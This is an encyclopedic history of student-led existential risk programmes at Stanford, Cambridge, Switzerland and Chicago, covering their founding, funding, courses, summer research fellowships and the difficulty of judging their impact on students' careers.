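# Student-led existential risk initiatives at Stanford, Cambridge and other universities

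## What a university existential risk initiative is

A university existential risk initiative is a usually small organisation that brings students and recent graduates into work on dangers that could end human civilisation or permanently cripple it. The main examples began between 2020 and 2022 at Stanford, Cambridge and the University of Chicago, and in Switzerland. Their organisers taught introductory courses, ran reading groups and conferences, and paid young people to spend a summer on a mentored research project. Most of the money came from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. As of late 2026, all four programmes still exist in some form, three of them under new names, and most now focus mainly on artificial intelligence.

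### The risks

The standard definition of "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risk* (2013), he applies the term to anything that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or a drastic and permanent loss of that life's potential for a good future. The definition therefore includes some futures in which people survive, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Extinction counts as a catastrophe only if it comes early because, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will become too cold and diffuse to support life.

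"Global catastrophic risk" is a broader term than "existential risk", and funders and universities often prefer it. A US Senate bill defined it as the risk of events serious enough to harm, set back or destroy civilisation worldwide, according to ProPublica's *S.4488* (2022). Roger Pielke Jr. notes in *Global Existential Risks* that the resulting law limited "existential risk" to human extinction, a narrower meaning than Bostrom's. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but probably not an existential one.

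The programmes have not distinguished between the two terms in practice. Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) treats them as synonyms in the notice for its 2026 student fellowship, *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative Summer Fellowship*, and defines both as risks that could cause civilisation to collapse. This definition is loose enough that a student of climate policy does not have to show that warming could kill everyone to qualify.

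The same notice lists the four threats that recur in this history: nuclear war, pandemics, hostile or uncontrolled AI, and climate change severe enough to make thriving civilisations impossible. Pandemics may be natural or engineered, and the engineered kind worries many people in the field more. The astrophysicist Martin Rees explained why in Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026): inspectors can detect a nuclear weapons programme, but one person in a laboratory can create a pathogen. One argument for studying the threats together is that nuclear winter, a volcanic eruption and climate change could all cause food shortages, so a plan for feeding people without normal harvests would help against each of them. However, most of the programmes eventually stopped treating the four threats equally.

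### Effective altruism and field-building

Many of the organisers, fellows and donors came from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find ways to do the most good with their money and careers. Longtermism, one strand of the movement, holds that improving the long-run future is among the most important things anyone can do now, because future people could vastly outnumber those alive today. On that view, even a small cut in the probability of extinction can be worth more than a large benefit to the present generation. People can also want to prevent a nuclear war without being longtermists, and the academic study of existential risk has other roots. An abstract in Polycrisis Transition's *Existential Risk Studies* divides the field's history into three waves: a transhumanist one, a longtermist one close to effective altruism, and a recent one that draws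 on disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. The student programmes grew up mostly around the longtermist wave, and their organisers knew that this could put people off. *Introducing the Existential Risks Introductory Course (ERIC)* explains that the Cambridge group left effective altruism out of the branding for an introductory course in early 2022, hoping to reach a different audience.

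Field-building is spending meant to increase the number and skill of the people who work on a problem. For example, a donor worried about pandemics could fund a course, fellowship or conference that might lead several students to become virologists, instead of paying one virologist's salary. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, made a field-building case for the Stanford programme in *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, written soon after the programme's first big conference in April 2021. It argued that few organisations worked on these risks, that money goes further in a young organisation than in an established one, and that other leading universities might copy Stanford. It also hoped for a "talent pipeline", a steady supply of people who would work on the subject for all or part of their careers.

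Open Philanthropy used similar language about Cambridge. It awarded its 2022 grant for a summer research programme there through a call for outreach projects to enlarge the community of people who want to improve the long-term future, according to the grant text in Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative — Summer Research Program*. It placed a later grant, described in *Existential Risks Alliance Cambridge Fellowship*, in a focus area for growing and empowering the community that works on global catastrophic risk. So it funded student research at least partly to bring more people into these communities. The grant categories show only the funder's purpose; the fellows may have had other purposes, and the research may have had value of its own.

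The success of field-building depends on its counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme. Suppose that twenty students complete a fellowship and eight later work on existential risk. If six of those eight would have done so anyway, the programme added two people to the field and perhaps brought the other six in a little sooner. Nobody can observe what the students would have done without the programme, so evaluators have to estimate its impact. Founders Pledge acknowledged this difficulty in its recommendation, writing that a student who became interested through Stanford might have no effect on the world for many years, and that the programme might be only one of many influences on that student's career.

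### Centres, initiatives and clubs

Universities house several kinds of organisation concerned with these risks, and outsiders often mix them up.

A research centre employs academics whose main job is to study the subject. The example closest to this history is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which Rees started in 2012 with the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. CSER describes itself on its *About us* page as an interdisciplinary research centre within the university. Physics Today reported that its researchers have worked inside government agencies and joined role-playing exercises with military leaders. CSER also teaches a one-year master's degree, which began in 2025 with about 30 students from 14 countries.

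A student initiative, by contrast, works mainly with people who do not yet have a career in the field. Any research it produces comes largely from them, over a summer or alongside a degree. The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) was a separate organisation from CSER, though they sometimes held events together. In March 2025 they jointly hosted a free talk on careers in preventing human extinction, which the Cambridge Festival listed for adults and for young people aged 12 and over.

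Campus AI safety clubs deal only with the threat from advanced AI. AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from such systems through technical research or policy. NAISI's *Nottingham's Student-Run AI Safety Group* describes a club run by students, with a messaging group, introductory reading and separate courses on technical safety and governance. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub, by contrast, is a network of students and working professionals, and part of a grant described in Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge AI Safety Hub Operating Costs* went to staff salaries.

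In these circles, a "fellowship" can mean a full-time paid research post or a discussion course that a student fits around lectures, such as the six-week *Introductory Fellowship* run by UChicago EA, the effective altruism group at Chicago. In what follows, a "summer research fellowship" always means a paid programme of about eight to ten weeks in which a junior researcher carries out a project with a mentor.

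In *Announcing ERA* (2022), Nandini Shiralkar counted five organisations whose acronyms ended in "-ERI" and called the situation "just very confusing". One of the five, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), is a charity that handles money and services for university groups, not a student programme.

### How far students led them

"Student-led" fits some of these programmes much better than others. Senior academics ran the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) from the start. Stephen Luby, a professor of medicine, and Paul Edwards, who directed the university's programme in science, technology and society, were its co-leaders when it launched in May 2020. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020) described an alliance of three academic units with the local effective altruism community. Students were partners in that alliance,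 so "student-led" exaggerates their position.

The label "student-led" fits Cambridge better, but only partly. CERI began in April 2021 as a project at the university. According to Shiralkar, students alone ran some of its activities, including the introductory course, but the summer fellowship, its largest and most expensive activity, relied on both students and full-time community builders, people whose job is to recruit and support members of a movement.

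The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) was a project of a national association, Effective Altruism Switzerland, according to the EA Forum's *Swiss Existential Risk Initiative*. It sought to involve researchers and professors as well as students.

Chicago's programme grew out of work by both students and faculty. *The Chicago School of Existential Risk (CSXR)*, on the website of the student group UChicago EA, advertised a full-time summer fellowship on AI and biosecurity. The University of Chicago Magazine reported that Daniel Holz, a physicist at the university, was meanwhile planning an Existential Risk Laboratory, or XLab, and using a course on threats to civilisation as a trial run for it. In a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, in *Doomsday Clock*, Holz recalled that students wanted to learn about the subject and make a difference, but he had nothing to offer them. Good Ventures'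 *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)* gives the Chicago School as XLab's former name, which suggests that the two efforts had merged by 2025. XLab now belongs to the university's Physical Sciences Division and hires staff with grant money, according to a University of Chicago job advertisement.

| Programme | Founded | Original host | Later name | Status in late 2026 |
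|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERI | 2020 | CISAC, Stanford University | None | Active at Stanford; covers all four threats |
| CERI | 2021 | Project at the University of Cambridge | ERA, for the fellowship only; the student group kept the name CERI | ERA runs AI fellowships in Cambridge; CERI was last visibly active in March 2025 |
| CHERI | By 2021 | Effective Altruism Switzerland | Pivotal Research | Runs fellowships in London on AI, and since 2026 on biodefence |
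| Chicago School of Existential Risk | By 2022 | University of Chicago | XLab | Active at Chicago; its 2026 fellowship covered AI and nuclear security |

Two of the dates are approximate. In 2024 Pivotal Research described that summer's fellowship as its fourth, so the first was in 2021 if it ran every year. Holz told Physics Today that Chicago's summer programme began in 2022.

The programmes share origins but now differ in the subjects they cover and the people they admit. SERI's 2026 symposium had sessions on AI, energy, biodefence and weapons of mass destruction, and its summer fellowship admits only Stanford students. ERA recruits internationally for a ten-week programme on catastrophic AI risk that starts in January 2027, and welcomes entrepreneurs and doctoral students. Pivotal has broadened its scope again somewhat. Tobias Häberli, a co-director, announced its first biodefence fellowship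 for August 2026, alongside its continuing work on AI.

### What a programme can achieve

Organisers have claimed several kinds of success for these programmes, often at once. In 2023 ERA described its mission as growing the field of existential risk research, but added that its fellowship aimed above all to form critical thinkers. *The University of Chicago* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's record of a grant to XLab, mentions building student and faculty interest. Producing research, training researchers, changing students' career plans and identifying people who are already committed are different achievements, and a programme could do well at one while failing at the rest. The main question of this history is how far the initiatives achieved each of them.

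The answer is hard to infer from a list of alumni. In a hypothetical case, a fellow named Anna, a second-year mathematics student, spends nine weeks in Cambridge writing a paper on how governments could check that companies obey limits on AI training. A year after graduating, she takes a job at an AI policy institute. The programme's organisers could truthfully report both facts to a donor.

The paper may be what mattered. In that case Anna's job is irrelevant, and the argument depends on whether experts find the paper sound, whether other researchers or officials use it, and whether somebody else would soon have written it anyway.

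Or the paper was mediocre but worth writing because it taught Anna to narrow a question, take criticism from a mentor and finish what she started. XLab's organisers emphasised this benefit in 2026, when *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab* presented the fellowship as practice for leading one's own research programme. An evaluator would test for it by comparing Anna's later work with that of equally able students who spent the summer elsewhere.

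Anna may also have planned to become a software engineer at a bank until the summer changed her mind. A record of her plans from before she applied would be good evidence for that. Her recollection two years later would be weaker evidence, since people tend to tidy up the story of how they chose a career. The later careers of applicants who narrowly missed a place would be the best evidence, because these applicants resemble Anna in most respects but did not do the fellowship.

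Finally, Anna may have decided on AI policy long before, and the organisers recognised a strong candidate. Selecting people like her still introduces them to mentors and spares employers some of the work of finding them. But the field would probably have had Anna anyway, so a donor who counts her as a new recruit overstates what the money bought. Admission criteria give some indication of how common such cases are, and they have varied. In its 2024 call, Pivotal was especially keen on applicants with little experience and a deep interest in the subject. XLab's ideal applicant in 2026 had already shown commitment to a career in AI safety or nuclear security. However, these criteria describe the people organisers hoped to attract, and those who enrolled may have been different.

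More than one of these accounts can be true of the same person. If Anna had written in her application that she wanted to work at a policy institute, the claim that the fellowship changed her career would be much weaker, but she might still have written a useful paper and become a better researcher.

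## Stanford, 2018–2021: from a freshman course to a funded initiative

### Preventing Human Extinction

Stephen Luby grew up in Omaha, Nebraska, beside an air command base that he thought was especially vulnerable to Soviet missiles. The Stanford Daily's *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction* (2020) traces his interest in the end of humanity to his childhood there. He became an epidemiologist, and in the summer of 2017 he emailed Paul Edwards, whom he had never met, to ask whether he wanted to teach a course on preventing human extinction. Stanford had just hired Edwards, who was still in Ann Arbor. Edwards had worked on climate change for 30 years and, before that, on the role of computers in nuclear war. He told The Stanford Daily that he said yes immediately.

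Luby believed a university was the right place for this work. According to the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability, he has argued that governments are short-sighted, charities lack resources and companies have no incentive to protect humanity.

The two men first taught the course, THINK 65, in spring 2019. *Stanford course on human extinction and cognitive biases strikes a chord* (Stanford News, 2020) reported that they expected about 40 students and got almost 100. About 100 enrolled the next year too. These numbers are a little less impressive given that Stanford required every first-year student to take a course from its Thinking Matters programme, which included THINK 65. Some students probably chose it because it sounded more exciting than the alternatives. But the requirement also meant the course could reach people who had never thought about existential risk, which is hard for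 a fellowship that picks applicants for their interest in the subject.

The spring 2020 syllabus, *Preventing Human Extinction* (Edwards and Luby, 2020), gave two of its 19 lectures to each of four threats. The pandemic lectures covered natural disease and synthetic biology, with an article on Canadian researchers who had rebuilt an extinct poxvirus for $100,000 using mail-order DNA. For nuclear war, students read a timeline of accidental near-misses and worked through the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle about why rivals fail to cooperate. The environmental lectures covered climate change and other planetary limits, such as fresh water. The AI readings began with killer robots and China's ambitions, and ended with chapters of Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* in which a machine takes over the world.

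Most of the other lectures covered why people find such dangers hard to think about and what people could do about them. One obstacle is availability bias, the tendency to give more weight to whatever comes easily to mind. Most people cannot picture a nuclear winter, so they discount it. Partly to counter this, Luby and Edwards assigned fiction, including David Mitchell's story "The Siphoners". They also warned against looking for a "silver bullet" and preferred "silver buckshot", their term for many partial measures used together. One lecture was about whether it matters if humans go extinct sooner rather than later, the question behind longtermism, but the rest of the course did not depend on a longtermist answer.

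Written work made up 60 per cent of the grade, and participation in discussion sections another 30 per cent. The written work formed a single term-long project, for which each student chose a threat and wrote an annotated bibliography, an essay on a pathway and its obstacles, a revision memo with an outline, and a final paper. Henry Bradley wrote about a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and Zixian Ma about extinction caused by a misaligned AI system.

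The 2020 class met on Zoom because of COVID-19, which neither professor treated as an existential threat. For Luby, an existential threat meant extinction or a disaster that would leave the survivors largely illiterate, with all science and art lost and no hope of recovery. Brooke Swain, a student, said the pandemic let the class discuss policy instead of spending a long time proving that the danger was real. Edwards noted that drastic changes in people's behaviour had cut global carbon dioxide emissions by only 5 to 8 per cent, and concluded that real cuts would have to come from changes to infrastructure.

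Vinjai Vale, who took the course as a freshman, told Stanford News that it had led to his interest in the technical and regulatory problems of AI. Field-builders hope for this effect, but a university news office is likely to quote enthusiastic students. Edwards had expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but found that some cared more about an AI as smart as humans destroying mankind, according to a 2023 report in the Anchorage Daily News. They could have picked up this worry before they enrolled, or from Tegmark's book.

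### Who founded SERI

Kuhan Jeyapragasan was the student most involved in what came next. He entered Stanford in 2015 planning to become a doctor, but began to doubt that medicine was the best way to help people. A web search for the most impactful careers led him to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation within effective altruism. He went to a few meetings of the campus group, Stanford EA, but felt out of his depth and stayed away for about three years. In 2019 he took another member's place at a retreat for group organisers, where he learned that the Centre for Effective Altruism paid people to run local groups. From that September, a grant paid him to organise Stanford EA for 20 hours a week while he finished a master's degree.

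Jeyapragasan explained his reasons in a 2022 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours. He argued that a career lasts roughly 80,000 working hours, and that persuading someone else to switch to more valuable work takes far fewer. Universities also bring together many ambitious people who have not yet decided what to do with their lives. This is the basic argument for field-building, and Jeyapragasan was about to help run a programme based on it.

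In December 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended $250,000 to Stanford for Luby and Edwards's work, according to its *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*. The two professors planned to spend the money on student research and a speaker series. SERI announced the same two activities when it launched on 15 May 2020, so the professors had the money and the outline of a programme five months before the initiative became public.

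Accounts of who brought these people together differ. Luby told The Stanford Daily that someone from effective altruism, "maybe Kuhan", had contacted the professors, and that Open Philanthropy had contacted him. Two days after publishing its article, the newspaper amended it to clarify that Jeyapragasan had not linked Luby and Edwards to the funding, and that he had designed SERI with others. Stanford EA's *Meet the Team* says that Jeyapragasan and the group's members founded SERI, and does not mention the professors. This account is hard to reconcile with the December grant, and it comes from an unfinished recruitment page on which several entries still have the placeholder "Alumni Name".

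Students did much of the work. SERI had around 20 undergraduate members in its first weeks, some of them alumni of THINK 65 and others members of Stanford EA, and their first project was to design a summer programme. The professors contributed the course, the grant and their standing in the university. Their affiliation also gave SERI its home at CISAC, part of Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies. As an official university programme, SERI could hire staff through Stanford, which an ordinary student society could not. By 2022 Jeyapragasan was its programme director and only full-time employee. Luby and Edwards handled strategy and administration alongside their teaching, and student organisers did most of the remaining work.

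SERI started without a settled account of how its activities would lead to its goal. Jeyapragasan recalled an open-ended mandate to promote education and research on existential risk at Stanford. Amy Dunphy, another student, emphasised friendship and wanted a community of people who approached the problem from different angles. Edwards and his colleagues, meanwhile, had created an academic track called Catastrophic Risks and Solutions in the university's science, technology and society programme. It covered disasters well short of extinction, such as a large earthquake in the Bay Area.

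### The first two summers

The first summer programme ran remotely from 22 June to 28 August 2020 and was open only to Stanford students. SERI planned to support 10 to 20 undergraduate projects with stipends of $7,500 each, paid for by Open Philanthropy. Jeyapragasan later said the organisers wanted to make work on existential risk a concrete career option. Students worried about engineered pandemics had almost nothing comparable to the standard textbooks, interview guides and internships, some designed for first-years, that aspiring software engineers can find.

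According to the newspaper's May article, applicants had to find a mentor and write a project proposal, but its June article says that they proposed risks to investigate and the programme matched them with mentors. Perhaps the organisers found mentors for applicants who did not have one. The difference matters for judging who got in, because an undergraduate who can persuade an academic to supervise a ten-week project already has initiative and probably some contacts.

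Jeyapragasan was impressed by scores of detailed applications, which dealt with nuclear policy, bioengineering and, most often, climate change. SERI could not have funded them all, which would have cost millions of dollars according to The Stanford Daily. Even $2 million would cover $7,500 stipends for more than 250 students, so either there were far more applicants than "scores" suggests or the projects had other large costs. SERI invited unsuccessful applicants to do part-time projects or attend its speaker series.

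In 2021 the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (2021) opened the programme, still virtual and ten weeks long, to applicants worldwide. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, was not running its own summer fellowship that year, and some of its staff helped run Stanford's instead. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowship* records a $210,000 grant, made through BERI, for the stipends.

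Opening the programme worldwide probably changed who applied. SERI advertised it on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, and asked readers to tell members of their local groups. Many of the people who saw the notice must already have cared about existential risk, unlike a typical freshman looking for a required course. But SERI noted that junior researchers had few such opportunities that summer, and one of the mentors advised readers to apply to several programmes because most people need many applications to win one place. A summer at SERI could therefore have substantially improved the skills of a committed student with no other offer, even if it didn't change their convictions.

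SERI also gave inexperienced applicants detailed advice. Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Suggestions for Generating a Project Proposal for SERI's Summer Research Program* asks for fewer than 500 words, containing a research question, a method, an argument that the project would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and the applicant's main doubts about it. The guide includes pairs of good and bad examples:

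| Requirement | Acceptable | Too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Within scope | What climate models imply about the worst outcomes of solar geoengineering | How climate change affects health in California |
| Feasible in ten weeks | Simple models of bargaining in a crisis, to find ways of slowing escalation | Which government policies would best reduce pandemic risk |
| Informed by earlier work | Exercises that give forecasters the rapid feedback existing tools lack | Which institutions would better represent future generations, a question several papers had already answered |
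| Clear path to less risk | A design for screening DNA orders, to make the release of a synthetic pathogen less likely | How the social cost of carbon could justify faster emissions cuts |

As the California example shows, SERI was stricter than its broad subject list suggests. Climate change was one of the four threats, but a useful study of its effects on health did not qualify unless it addressed a worst-case scenario. A student mainly interested in climate policy would have had to change the question to fit. Even rejected applicants who followed the guide would have learned some basic research design, including how to look up earlier work and choose a manageable question.

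Projects from the first summer included a study of the nuclear hotline and forecasts of "AI takeoff", or how quickly AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. For the second summer, Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Summer 2021 Undergraduate Research Fellowship* lists nine featured projects. Their topics range from balanced diets after a sudden loss of sunlight to nationalism and nuclear risk in India, and at least three are about AI or machine learning. Only one, on novel ecosystems, is mainly environmental, although climate change had dominated the applications a year earlier. Nine featured projects are too few to show that the programme had already begun to move towards AI.

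### Reading groups and the April 2021 conference

During term, SERI ran reading groups on AI safety, on existential risk and the social sciences, and on *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. It ran another on biosecurity with Cambridge University. The groups cost little and took less time than a ten-week summer project, so a student who had enjoyed THINK 65 could join one to explore a single threat further.

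The Stanford Existential Risks Conference took place online on 17 and 18 April 2021. Admission was free, and the application took about five minutes. Speakers included Ord, the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Paul Christiano, and Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO. Attendees could get a copy of *The Precipice* by mail, and Open Philanthropy agreed to reimburse SERI for the books.

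The conference was as much for making contacts as for learning. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative promised opportunities for mentors to meet mentees, funders to meet grantees and employers to meet future employees. It particularly wanted faculty, professionals and students "highly motivated to pursue careers mitigating existential risks". The question-and-answer speakers listed in *What Questions Should We Ask Speakers at the Stanford Existential Risks Conference?* (kuhanj, 2021) included a research analyst from Open Philanthropy, the founder of another philanthropic organisation and a careers adviser from 80,000 Hours. Luby joined a panel on teaching longtermism with professors from Oxford, Yale and MIT. The conference gave students who were already interested an unusually quick way to meet the people who controlled grants and jobs, but it was less obviously suited to persuading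 students who weren't.

Jeyapragasan believed that the conference was a large part of the inspiration for Cambridge's CERI, which began the same month. He also said that conversations at the conference led to a series of talks on careers in US policy.

### The case for giving SERI money

Founders Pledge recommended SERI to donors soon after the conference. It considered existential risks important and neglected, but a donor who agrees still needs a reason to fund a student programme at Stanford rather than, say, a biosecurity laboratory.

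Founders Pledge gave the university's prestige as one reason. It argued that Stanford and CISAC lent SERI credibility, access to talented people and the ability to bring important guests together, and cited the conference line-up as evidence. The line-up is decent evidence that SERI could attract well-known people, including some, like Gottemoeller, from outside effective altruism. But many speakers already worked on existential risk or funded others who did, and they might have accepted the same invitation from a less famous university. Founders Pledge also pointed to CISAC's political connections, noting that Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, began her career with a fellowship there. Her career shows what a CISAC fellowship can lead to, but it is little guide to what undergraduates will do after ten weeks of remote research.

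Founders Pledge's argument for SERI relied mostly on the talent pipeline. Founders Pledge found it plausible, from its "experience over the last 2 years", that some of SERI's students could become leading scholars or policymakers. SERI was only about a year old and had completed one summer programme, so no student had had time to become a leading policymaker. Founders Pledge also expected results to be slow, so donors had to rely on how plausible the pipeline seemed.

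The first step of the mechanism was plausible, since THINK 65 introduced about 100 mostly uncommitted freshmen a year to the subject and some of them joined SERI. However, SERI also took members from Stanford EA who had often thought about existential risk already, so a count of successful alumni would overstate SERI's influence. The many applicants it turned away in 2020 would have made a useful comparison group.

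Founders Pledge also expected other universities to copy a successful programme, because administrators at elite universities watch their peers when they decide what to fund. Cambridge soon had its own initiative, as predicted, but the idea seems to have spread through a conference for people interested in existential risk rather than through administrators. That kind of imitation is faster and cheaper, and it also tends to reproduce the programme where there are already sympathetic students.

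A prestigious postdoctoral post at Stanford could also make very applied work a less risky career choice for philosophers. Hilary Greaves had observed that philosophers may not regard such work as intellectually demanding, so doctoral students often put it off. CISAC wanted about $100,000 a year for the post, whose holder would also teach one or two undergraduate courses. It wanted another $100,000 towards the salary of Edwards, who did not have tenure and depended on grants and gifts. A donor who followed the recommendation would therefore mainly have paid for academic staff, and the promised pipeline of students would have benefited indirectly, through more teaching and supervision.

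Finally, Founders Pledge did not reach its conclusion independently. It disclosed that it had drawn on the expertise and background research of Open Philanthropy, which was SERI's main funder and had made unrelated grants to Founders Pledge. It also cited SERI's collaboration with the Future of Humanity Institute as a reason for trust, although the institute's staff were helping to run the summer programme. A small donor may reasonably defer to a large one that has investigated a charity, particularly if the large donor has also funded it. But the recommendation added little evidence to Open Philanthropy's original judgement. If Open Philanthropy was wrong, for instance about how many students would have entered the field anyway, Founders Pledge was likely to repeat the mistake.

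## Cambridge, Switzerland and Chicago, 2021–2022: how the summer fellowships worked

### Three new programmes

According to Trinity College Cambridge's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship* (2023), Nandini Shiralkar founded CERI in April 2021 and started its summer research fellowship during the pandemic. The fellowship had ten paid places in its first summer. *May-August 2021* (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021) reports a grant of $50,450 to EA Cambridge, the local effective altruism group, for the fellows' pay. Daniel and colleagues thought a summer fellowship could help people catch up with the movement's ideas and find out whether research suited them, which fellows could do without discovering anything new.

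CERI kept Stanford's basic format of a stipend, a mentor and a research project. The main differences were that students and community builders ran it instead of professors and that, by 2022, its fellows lived together in Cambridge.

Naomi Nederlof of EA Geneva founded CHERI, which borrowed from Stanford more openly. The Stanford Daily reported that SERI had promised at its launch to "foster engagement from students and professors to produce meaningful work". CHERI used almost the same words in its mission statement, which survives in EA Forum's *Pivotal Research (prev. CHERI)*, but added researchers to the students and professors and promised participants skills, knowledge and a network. Jeyapragasan believed the Stanford conference had inspired CERI, but it cannot have inspired CHERI, whose first grant is dated 2 April 2021, two weeks before the conference.

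That grant came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports projects meant to improve humanity's long-run prospects, and provided $34,064 for a six-week programme with up to ten students. Ozzie Gooen, who assessed the application as a guest manager, explained the reasoning in the fund's *May 2021* (2021). EA Geneva had run events before without notable problems, and a programme this small seemed manageable. But nobody had run this programme before, and Nederlof still needed more advisers for the students.

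Gooen was less sure about the quality of the students. SERI and other programmes accepted applicants from anywhere in the world, so the strongest Swiss students could go to them instead. CHERI needed promising students at Swiss universities who would not join a competing programme, and Gooen did not know how many there were.

Gooen recommended the grant anyway, partly because the Future of Humanity Institute's earlier summer programme had seemed good but too small and was not running in 2021, so there was probably room for another. Gooen admitted that such summer projects often did not seem directly useful, and valued them mainly as hints of what the students might do later. If the model worked, other cities with strong effective altruism groups could copy it.

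CHERI had planned to admit students at Swiss universities and Swiss students abroad, but it opened the programme to other Europeans when demand from elsewhere was higher than expected. In July the fund gave it another $11,094 for four extra students referred by other summer programmes that were full. According to *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021), Asya Bergal, the fund's chair, was unsure how good such a new programme would be, but thought some students could learn a lot from even a somewhat structured summer of research. Bergal also worried about the effect on the group if CHERI accepted some students without paying them.

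Four students whom established programmes thought worth referring had nowhere else to go that summer. Without CHERI, they probably would not have had a paid research project, though they had already chosen the field by applying elsewhere. The referrals did not show whether Switzerland had enough good students of its own.

The Chicago School of Existential Risk differed most from the other programmes. It offered undergraduates and graduate students 12 weeks of full-time, in-person research, which its organisers hoped would inform government policy. In 2022 they advertised only to students at their own university, as SERI had in 2020, and about two-thirds of the fellows were new to effective altruism and existential risk.

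By the following spring it had a new name and looked more like its counterparts. The UChicago Existential Risk Laboratory (2023) invited applications from any student allowed to work in the United States, cut the programme to ten weeks and added nuclear risk and extreme climate change to its subjects. It still wanted at least half the projects to be about AI.

### One summer in Cambridge

Oscar Delaney, one of CERI's 24 fellows in 2022, worked with another fellow, Hanna Pálya, on how to screen orders for synthetic DNA to stop malicious customers from making dangerous pathogens with it. A year earlier, SERI had used a very similar project as a model in its guide for applicants.

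Like the other 650 or so applicants, Delaney had to answer essay questions by 3 April. The essays took about two hours. Two people marked each application blind, including the organiser responsible for the relevant risk. The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative judged candidates on their ability to contribute to existential risk research and their motivation to reduce such risks.

The long application annoyed some people. If each of the 650 applicants spent two hours on it, they spent about 1,300 hours in total, and almost all of them were rejected. One critic knew people who had spent more than five hours on applications to these fellowships and then had no idea what they had done wrong. The critic suggested a shorter first stage and feedback for applicants who narrowly missed a place.

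Shiralkar replied that the organisers had considered a shorter form but wanted the questions to help applicants explore the field and organise their thoughts. Several applicants had told them they learned something from filling it in. A successful applicant agreed, having spent hours reading research agendas to check that the proposed project filled a real gap. This defence is reasonable for people who enjoy that kind of work, but it comes from the organisers and someone who got in. The same applicant conceded the point about feedback, which might have taken somebody a few hundred hours to write.

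Candidates who passed the essay stage had a short interview, and CERI planned to tell the successful ones by mid or late April. More than 60 per cent of those it chose were undergraduates.

The organisers used the weeks before July to develop the fellows' projects and find them mentors. The lead for each risk area did the matching, considering the project and the kind of supervision that would help the fellow most in the long run. Prospective mentors first filled in a form from the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) asking for their preferences and any projects they didn't have time to do themselves. CERI then sent them a list of fellows with similar interests. It paid mentors £40 an hour. Delaney and Pálya had two mentors.

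The ten-week programme began on 4 July. The fellows lived at Emmanuel College and shared an office in the centre of Cambridge, eating and working with about twenty people who cared about the same problems. CERI paid each fellow a stipend of £5,600 and covered their room, food and travel. The fellows met their mentors weekly, put questions to visiting experts and went on trips to Oxford and London.

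The organisers also advised fellows. One of CERI's co-leaders, who also led SERI's work on nuclear risk, published some of the comments they had made to fellows at both programmes that summer. Many were about how a paper could lead anyone to act. When one fellow hoped that a project would increase peace between two hostile parties, the co-leader asked what would have to happen immediately before that, who would have to do it, and how the research would influence those people.

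The co-leader also told fellows to replace words such as "likely" with a number, and to spend five minutes listing objections to a claim without trying to answer them. Fellows were told to commit to a conclusion and state it in a summary at the top of the paper, which should give the reader about 80 per cent of the paper's value. The co-leader thought junior researchers tended to read for too long before they began to write. Starting a draft early would show them where their argument had gaps, and they could then read what they needed to fill them.

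CERI intended most projects to end as a post on the EA Forum or a document for a decision-maker within effective altruism. The co-leader therefore considered a bibliography unnecessary, and when a fellow searched the academic literature for a minor definition, told them to make one up next time. A busy grantmaker might well prefer a paper written this way, but a fellow who went on to a doctorate would have to unlearn some of these habits. The co-leader accepted that a project at this career stage could be mainly for building skills. One reader went further and advised beginners to choose smaller, more manageable problems, having seen people take on hugely important ones, get stuck and produce nothing.

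Delaney and Pálya presented their work at the closing symposium on 5 September. Other fellows spoke about government surveillance with AI, outbreak detection in West Africa and the risks of solar geoengineering research. The organisers put most of the talks on YouTube but held some back, sometimes because the details might help someone do harm. According to a footnote in the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative's *CERI Research Symposium Presentations*, the programme's theory of change was more about training fellows for later careers than about the direct effect of their summer research.

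### The three largest programmes in 2022

SERI, CHERI and CERI together received about 1,055 applications for 78 places that year, an acceptance rate of about 7 per cent. Organisers at each programme supplied the figures below, some of which reflect their plans at the start of the summer.

| | SERI | CHERI | CERI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | About 325 | About 80 | About 650 |
| Places | 33 | 21 | 24 |
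| Implied acceptance rate | About 10% | About 26% | About 4% |
| Length | 10 weeks | 8 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Stipend | $7,500 | CHF 6,000 (about $6,000) | £5,600 (about $7,000) |
| Time in person | Some fellows in Berkeley, the rest remote | At least one week at the start and a weekend at the end | Almost all fellows in Cambridge throughout |
| Written application | Short answers, with no project proposal | A one-page project or five possible research questions | Essays taking about two hours |
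| Later selection | Interview with the lead for the risk area | Interview and a test of reasoning, including a small essay | Short interview |

SERI's figures for the number of fellows are inconsistent. One count gives 11 in person and 17 remote, or 28 in total, while another gives 12 and 21, which matches the 33 in the table. Perhaps more people joined after the first count. With 28 fellows, the acceptance rate would have been about 9 per cent.

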